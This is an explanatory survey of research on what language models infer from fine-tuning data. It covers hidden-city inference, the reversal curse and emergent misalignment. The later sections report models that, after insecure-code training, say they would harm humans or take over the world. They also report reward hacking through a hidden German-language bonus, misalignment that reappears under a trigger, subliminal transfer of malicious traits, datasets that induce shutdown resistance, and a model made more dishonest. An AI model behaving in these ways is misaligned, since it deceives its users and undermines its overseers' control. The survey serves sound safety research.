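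A model doesn't have to solve this equation. Its pretraining text contained a lot about Paris, probably including its distance from many other cities. If fine-tuning changes the weights so that the network processes "City 50337" much as it processes "Paris", the loss decreases for all the statements about City 50337 at once.

The researchers hid the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and generated about 5,000 distances and compass directions for each. They used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the answer could not be guessed from a nearby city, and added noise so that the distances would not match figures the model had memorised. They trained ten models, each with different invented names for the cities.

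Without writing out any reasoning, the models named the right city 56% of the time. Choosing among the five cities without regard to the invented name would average 20%. The models could also use what they had inferred to pick a food eaten in the hidden city. From a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

The models did not consistently use their inference that the city was Paris, though. Their distance estimates for faraway cities held out of training were off by 283 km on average, and their estimates for cities less than 2,000 km away were worse. Somebody who had worked out that the city was Paris would find the distance to Brussels no harder to estimate than the distance to Sydney. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

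### Functions, coins and hidden values

A sceptic could say the models learned nothing about the world from this except a new name for a city they already knew. Treutlein and colleagues' other tasks go further in some respects.

| Hidden fact | What each training document contained | What GPT-3.5 could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a function, such as $x+14$ | One or more outputs of a function with a random name | Write the definition of most of the simple functions |
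| Which two of five functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the function | Pick the right pair more often than the baseline, but still rarely |
| The bias of a coin | Results of individual flips | Give a bias of 0.8 a higher probability after training on such a coin than after training on a 0.7 coin |
| The values of variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables was odd or even | Give the correct value an average probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |

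In the function task, the models had seen each input and output about 13 times on average, so they could have memorised the outputs. But no document contained a definition, and the models could define functions with large constants, such as $x+883$, which are probably rare in pretraining text. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add. They were also weak at combining functions, and beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another.

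The coin task shows that a model can accumulate evidence over many documents. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few documents would not be enough. The probabilities the models gave were not accurate in absolute terms, but researchers could use them to correctly sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models by the coin they had trained on.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers tried with both. On three of these, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new data of the kind it had trained on, so a closer fit to the training task does not fully explain the difference. This suggests that larger models infer more, but OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models or their fine-tuning differed, so size may not be the cause.

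### From a description to behaviour

Sometimes a training document states a fact but not what that fact implies for the model's own output. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then asked how Pangolin would answer an English question about the weather. The fine-tuning data contained no replies by Pangolin, and the prompt did not mention German, so a model could succeed only by acting on the description.

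The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% after fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, which the researchers could not distinguish from the 2% it scored before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases instead, it scored 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots at work did not help unless the data also included paraphrases. The model apparently needed varied wording to learn something it could apply more widely than a memorised sentence.

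Even the 17% average is low, and it may hide large differences between tasks, since a model that imitated one of the seven chatbots perfectly and failed on the rest would score 14%. Larger GPT-3 and LLaMA models did better than smaller ones. Part of that improvement reflects skill at the tasks themselves, because small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. However, small models could repeat the descriptions well when asked, so they had stored the facts but could not act on them.

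An unreliable inference can still matter if later training rewards it. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write film reviews. The reward for a reply $y$ was

$$R(y)=\text{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot\text{german}(y),$$

where the first term ranges from 0 to 1 for how positive the review is, and $\text{german}(y)$ is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the prompt hinted at the bonus. Models that had earlier read about Pangolin were replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models whose fine-tuning data left Pangolin out never discovered the bonus and earned about 0.95.

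The same researchers also tested whether a model can infer which of two sources to trust. Two invented news outlets described chatbots differently, and other documents supported one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. When "TechNews" was right about 75% of the chatbots, GPT-3 followed it in 92% of new cases, although no document stated which outlet was more reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets results like this as abduction, or reasoning from observations to an explanation for them. In this test, the model only had to repeat the right description, which is easier than acting on it.

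### What fine-tuning adds to the network

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$. For an input $h$, the layer's output becomes

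$$(W+BA)h=Wh+BAh.$$

The researchers found that the added term $BAh$ almost always pointed along the same line, though it could have pointed in a different direction for every token. This held even when the model was reading an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had therefore done little more than add a multiple of one fixed vector $v$.

They then froze all the weights and trained only such a vector, which worked as well as LoRA or better on both tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the invented name occurred, so it acted rather like a dictionary entry for a new word. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the analysis to two tasks in which models learn a behaviour instead of a fact.

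Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents the hidden concept and has mechanisms that use it, and that training finds a vector that activates them. One small change would then let the model answer questions about a city's name, its country and its food. The explanation resembles the one for function vectors, and suggests inference should be much harder when the hidden fact involves a concept the model doesn't have.

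The obvious candidate for $v$ is the difference between the network's activity for "London" and for "City 12345". Adding this difference in an early layer works, but training produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions from it, and repeated training runs produced vectors unlike one another. Apparently, many changes to the network can have the same effect, and nobody has fully explained why.

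The ability is also fragile. Wen and colleagues found that it varied widely between pretraining checkpoints. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer of Gemma, the model answered almost none of the questions about the hidden cities and functions. It did much better when they applied LoRA to only one well-chosen layer, perhaps because this prevented overfitting.

Predicting which concept a model will learn from its data is harder than identifying the concept after a successful experiment. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of a model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from the coasts. He expected them to take on the politics people associate with each region. Both changed their political answers, but in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Liking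 a team doesn't logically imply any political view, so the models didn't fail at deduction, but the result is a reason not to assume that models will pick up whatever association seems natural to a person.

### The reversal curse

Models can fail to draw even a very short inference. If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, using 30 paraphrases of each that all kept the name and description in the same order. The largest model answered as follows.

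| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the order was reversed, so that the model saw the description and had to supply the name, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the dataset. Larger models and more data did not help, and neither did including other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

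The order of prediction explains this. A model that reads from left to right gives the sentence "A is B" the probability

$$p(A)\;p(\text{is}\mid A)\;p(B\mid A\text{ is}),$$

and training raises each factor. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) puts it, this directly reinforces predicting B from A, while the reversed question requires predicting A from B. Bayes' rule might seem to connect the two, but it applies to one joint distribution over pairs. "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and a model can consider one of them likely and the other unlikely without breaking any rule of probability. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step stores information about B in the network's representation of A, and that nothing in the loss makes it store information about A in the representation of B.

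The reversal curse doesn't arise when the fact is in the prompt. If a sentence in the prompt gives the director's name and then the film's title, the network can add a record of the name to the title's vector as it processes the title. When a question later repeats the title, attention can match the two occurrences and retrieve the name, much as an induction head does. The network therefore doesn't need a stored link from the film to its director.

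Models can sometimes make backward inferences from training despite the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues' models could find the input that produces a given output of a hidden function, although their training data always gave the input first. The researchers suggest that once a model has identified the function as $x+14$, it can use what it already knows about inverting functions. Models have no such general knowledge to connect a film title to an arbitrary name.

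### Can training supply the missing direction?

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reversal curse occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer. After training on "A is B" alone, the network gives every name the same score when it receives B, which fits the finding that GPT-3 did not favour the right name over a random one. The paper also proves that adding uninformative sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data breaks the curse in this network.

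A simplified case with one pair shows how that is possible. Suppose a table of weights has a column for each input, A and B, and a row for each answer, A and B:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 at the bottom left stores "A is B". The two on the diagonal store "A is A" and "B is B", and $x$ is the reversed fact, which no sentence sets directly. In this kind of network, gradient descent tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours simple, repetitive tables. For this table it equals

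$$\sqrt{3+x^2+2\,|1-x|},$$

which is 2.24 when $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x=1$. The simplest table that fits the training sentences therefore includes the reversed fact. Without "A is A" and "B is B", the diagonal can be zero, and the simplest table has $x=0$ as well.

The proof depends on strong assumptions, for example that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. Some of the added sentences may have done more than simplify the weights. For example, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" contains no new information, but trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife.

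Other remedies change what the model has to predict. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, report that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why this helps. They trained BERT to fill in blanks in both directions, and Gemma 3 to reproduce a full sentence after reading a copy with some words blanked out. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%. Both scored zero when the name that the reversed question asks for was never blanked out in training.

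So the models succeeded only if training had made them predict a name from its description. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and found the two no more closely linked than various other pairs of facts. They conclude that the network probably stores each direction as a separate entry. But they recorded the activity just before the answer, and since the two questions have different answers, the activity might differ there even if both answers came from one shared record. The evidence from blanking out names is stronger, and it suggests that these methods teach the model the reversed fact rather than how to infer it.

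### Questions that take two steps

Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version of the chatbot test, in which the prompt named the company that made the chatbot but not the chatbot. A model had to combine "Latent released Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German", which appeared in separate training documents. The best model scored 9%. With one prompt, GPT-3 models did answer in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts, but they rarely succeeded on the other tasks.

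Treutlein and colleagues' question about food also takes two steps, from the invented name to a country and from the country to a dish. Their models did far better on it, probably because only the link to the country was new. French food appeared in many pretraining documents, whereas both facts about Pangolin came from a small fine-tuning set. The ferry case is closer to Pangolin, since the timetable and the diary may each occur only once.

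The transformer's design adds a difficulty because the network passes through its layers only once before producing each token. It has to retrieve "Pangolin" early enough for later layers to retrieve "German". If the second fact is stored in earlier layers, the network can't go back to retrieve it. A model that writes "Latent's chatbot is Pangolin" before answering avoids the problem, because the name is then part of its input. The experiments did not allow this because they tested what a model can infer without writing out the intermediate step.

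Models sometimes carry out both steps of a two-step inference internally. Treutlein and colleagues cite an analysis of hidden representations that found evidence of this. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier work showed that identity statements like "Alice is Alice" can let a model chain two facts after training only on single-step questions. Perhaps these statements help because they train the network to treat a name it has retrieved like a name in its input.

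### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Coda-Forno and colleagues describe a general pattern in which models reason flexibly with information in the prompt but often fail to do so with information learned in training. They credit the finding about prompts to Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 controlled comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning. The reversal curse fits this pattern. But the flexibility has limits, since Lepori and colleagues found that models often cannot use a word grid they have worked out from the prompt.

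Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks when they put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. It essentially failed the tasks about cities, coins and hidden values. The comparison was uneven, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents for each hidden fact and the researchers didn't try to find a better prompt. But going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped, so the smaller number of documents may not be the main reason prompting did worse. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 made better use of the documents in its prompt.

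The two results probably differ because the tasks do. Reversing a fact requires one clear statement and a simple operation, which attention handles well. Locating a city from noisy distances requires combining many small pieces of evidence, none of which is informative alone. Gradient descent does this naturally, since each document moves the weights a little further in the same direction. GPT-3.5 also had to answer without written reasoning, and a model that could work through the distances in writing might do much better when given them in the prompt.

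If a model can draw a conclusion from the prompt but not from its weights, developers can write the conclusion into the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. Coda-Forno and colleagues, who also cite Lampinen and colleagues, agree that adding reversed statements can work, but warn that it may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases. Using this remedy also means accepting part of the folk theory that a model knows only what documents say, because a document now states the conclusion.

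### How much of this happens in pretraining?

Nearly all the successes come from fine-tuning on small artificial datasets. The city models trained only on thousands of statements about five places, while a web corpus might contain just a few sentences that hint at a fact among trillions of words. Treutlein and colleagues point out that inference from such a corpus could be harder, because most documents are irrelevant, or easier, because the hints would be more varied. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases suggests that variety matters a good deal. Treutlein and colleagues think that, for now, models are unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would raise safety concerns.

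There is better evidence that the failures also occur in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given only her name. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because GPT-4 supplied the list of parents, and its later training may have discouraged it from identifying private people. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

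Berglund and colleagues also cite a study that applied influence functions to pretraining. It found that documents mentioning the two names in the same order as the question had far more influence than documents that reversed them. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even training on the entire internet would not remove the problem, because most facts occur rarely. The training text will contain facts about famous people in both orders, but it may mention an obscure person's job in only one.

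To test directly whether a model can infer an unstated fact during pretraining, researchers could take a public pretraining corpus, delete every statement of the fact but leave the hints, and train a model on the rest. The fine-tuning experiments cannot replace this test, because their hints were highly concentrated and a model that already has a detailed representation of Paris only needs to connect a new name to it. Early in pretraining, a model would have to build that representation from the same documents that contain the hints.

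## Does training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

Berglund and colleagues' Pangolin experiment tested whether a model that had read a description of a chatbot would behave as described. In the experiments below, the training data show a behaviour without describing it, and researchers check whether the model's answers on other subjects change. One folk theory is that a model learns only what its examples show, so training on bad code affects only its code. The opposite theory is that a bad example reveals or creates a bad mind, so a model that sabotages code must be malicious in general. Experiments since 2025 contradict the first theory but give the second little support.

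### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. When people then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that it was willing to harm humans or wanted to take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%, which is the better estimate.

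The original study also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a security class. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither dataset produced the effect. The educational dataset is the more informative control because it also teaches the model to write insecure code. Such code helps a teacher who asks for it but harms a customer who doesn't know it is insecure, so the effect seems to depend on how the answer relates to the request.

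Later results are less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational version also raised misalignment significantly, though less than the insecure version did. In the paper's own ratings, neither version was clearly more misaligned than the other.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Since any fine-tuning can lower such ratings a little, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored in two training runs.

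| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

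Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), but the correlation depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion parameters. The learning rate also differed between models, so size may not be the only cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models.

Other kinds of training data do affect small models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became more misaligned on the sentence openings. Some of those openings concern people's safety, so this result partly reflects the behaviour the models were trained on. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test, which is better evidence that the training changed behaviour elsewhere.

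Copies of the models saved during the insecure-code runs suggest that learning the task and changing behaviour elsewhere are separate processes. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, but its other answers had not measurably changed. The average across the affected runs was also 93%. The researchers could not stop GPT-4o's training early, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding behaviour.

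### Self-descriptions, bird names and sports teams

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that is never named in their training data. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." A simpler process than self-examination might produce the same sentence. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* found that adding one vector to the network's activity could fully reproduce a self-description. If a vector makes the concept of insecurity more active whenever code comes up, it could make both insecure code and the word "insecure" more likely.

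The vectors were specific to each subject, so they are not evidence that the model has a general ability to inspect itself. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), self-descriptions also become weaker when a model shows the behaviour only after a trigger. One way to test the simpler explanation is to check whether the model also starts calling other people's code insecure.

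Side effects can be harmless. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models took on the persona of someone living in the nineteenth century, though *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happens only sometimes. The training examples contained nothing about steam engines or the current year. But old bird names probably appear in pretraining text alongside old spellings, opinions and inventions, so connecting them would help a model predict that text.

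Terry's experiment with sports teams shows that the connections between a narrow task and other behaviour are hard to guess in advance. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a model to name Southern teams and another to name coastal teams, using fewer than 100 answers for each. Both copies then answered nine political questions with a rating from 0 to 9. Their politics changed, but in no clear direction. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while both fine-tuned copies spread theirs much more widely. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always rated it at 9.

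The training may have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, since the original model usually denied having any. The experiment had no control that taught equally firm preferences about something without regional associations. The training may also have damaged the models. When asked to explain an answer about abortion, the coastal copy wrote, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Some of the political change may therefore be noise.

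### A character learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author and character, and fine-tuning makes some of them more influential. The idea resembles the Bayesian account of prompts, with characters in place of tasks.

Suppose a helpful programmer has a weight of 0.99 and a saboteur has a weight of 0.01. The programmer would put a security hole in ordinary code 5% of the time, and the saboteur would do so 80% of the time. Each insecure example is then 16 times as likely to come from the saboteur, and two of them raise the saboteur's weight to 0.72. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would write it, so the example would hardly change the weights, which would explain the educational control.

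Gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, though, and the example leaves out an obvious candidate, the careless programmer, who also writes insecure code but wishes nobody harm. The explanation therefore needs evidence of which character the training strengthens.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into a small number of active features, chosen here from 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction $d$ in the layer. The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and then tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activity $h$:

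$$h \leftarrow h + s\,d.$$

The most effective feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". A positive $s$ made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and a negative $s$ made the misaligned models give fewer misaligned answers. Several other effective features responded to sarcasm or satirical advice. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation, because they change the behaviour in both directions. But the name "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate the feature. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of features and bad behaviour.

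Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test whether the misaligned models had only copied a malicious style from their training answers, which came from a model told to get things wrong. In this experiment, a reasoning model wrote its own answers and received a higher reward for worse ones. It also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward carries far less information than a full answer, which suggests that the model already had something like this persona before this training.

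The effect was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Such a small amount of unrelated advice would probably not have worked if training on insecure code had built a new malicious mind from nothing.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for likely sources of the features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but only retraining a model without such stories could show that the features come from them.

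### Worn-down alignment, or a new character?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that post-training added. In support, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that scored higher for alignment before fine-tuning lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60). However, a model with a high score also has more to lose, and they acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

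Erosion does not easily explain two other results. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Training on secure code also changes the weights, but it caused little or no misalignment. Both explanations can still be partly right, since weakening the usual helpful assistant makes other characters more likely to appear.

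The change is rarely uniform. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a GPT-4o model that insecure-code training had made misaligned and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. Its rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions fell to 0.1%, but misalignment returned on two of them when the prompt included coding instructions like those in the original training. The further training may therefore hide the behaviour in ordinary conversation without removing it. The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. Wen and colleagues found that the same insecure-code training made some pretraining checkpoints slightly safer.

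Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a behaviour stays in the setting where a model learned it. They mention an incident at OpenAI, in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona and the chatbot started bringing up goblins under other personas. For their own experiment they trained 120 models, each on one of four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user) and under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role. They measured narrowness as

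$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average } B(\text{other prompts}),$$

where $B$ is the rate of the behaviour. Behaviour learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The further a prompt moved the network's activity from its default state, the narrower the result, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3 and 0.59 in Llama 3.1.

To test the cause, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. They then taught it flattery under that prompt. The flattery spread much further, with $\Delta$ falling from 26.0 to 5.6 points. But $\Delta$ also fell, to 16.9, in a comparison that barely changed the distance to the default, so some of the extra spread must come from the additional training itself. For goblins, making the playful prompt more like the default reduced $\Delta$ only from 61.9 to 51.3.

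### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, differs from the earlier cases because a reader can't see a connection between the data and the side effect, even in hindsight. In the procedure Nief and colleagues describe, a "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A "student" model that never receives the instruction trains on about 10,000 of these lists, and sometimes then names the cat as its favourite animal.

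This cannot be inference from meaning in the ordinary sense, since a list like "412, 533, 654" says nothing about cats in any language or code that the student has learned. The effect is easier to understand as a by-product of shared weights. Suppose a network has two weights, starting at zero. Its digit predictions depend on $w_1+2w_2$ and its liking for cats on $w_1$ alone. The teacher has $w_1=3$ and $w_2=0$, so its digit score is 3. Gradient descent on the digits moves the student's weights in the ratio 1 to 2 until

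$$w_1=0.6,\qquad w_2=1.2,\qquad w_1+2w_2=3.$$

The student now matches the teacher's digits exactly and has also acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student were a different network, in which that preference depended on a third weight, training on the same numbers would not change it. This is why a common starting point should matter. The real teacher differs from the student in its prompt rather than its weights, but a prompt can act much like a small change of weights.

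Experiments on the training data suggest the same kind of process. Nief and colleagues cite a finding that the trait passes through the few positions where the teacher's instruction changes which digit it chooses, and that leaving those positions out of training eliminates the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the five tokens the instruction affected most in a sequence accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference it made when the trait was a liking for owls, and 71% when the trait was malicious responses.

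The effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many independent directions the added matrices can use. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while full fine-tuning removed the effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training, which introduces it as Qwen, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The model's ordinary rate was 8.9%. Such a large drop would be unexpected if the student had learned a fact about wolves from the numbers.

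Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That is plausible for the open models they tested, but the most consistent results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method they could not inspect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes that service as changing all the weights and, if that is correct, LoRA cannot fully explain subliminal learning.

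### Predicting the side effects

If fine-tuning shifts a model towards a character, the change in one subject should help to predict the change in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured unsafe answers on other subjects. The rates inside and outside the training subject roughly followed

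$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted all five models closely. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so less spread usually meant less learning of the intended behaviour as well.

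Training only some layers changed the slope. It was 0.63 when the researchers trained the three earliest layers and 0.37 when they trained the three latest. If $\alpha$ were −1 in both cases, a model with 84% unsafe medical answers would give 36% unsafe do-it-yourself answers with the first slope and 26% with the second. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The line is also less accurate for a model that was not used to fit it, especially for unsafe advice, and it is useful only if someone already knows which behaviour to measure.

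People do poorly when they have to predict from examples of the training data alone how a model's behaviour will change. Ye and colleagues built an automated search that produced 6,575 datasets with side effects that are hard to anticipate, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. They showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would induce, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. People would probably do better on ordinary datasets, because the search favoured surprising ones. Some of the effects may also be small, since a dataset qualified if it raised a behaviour detectably above its usual rate. But surprises also occur in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which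 Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.
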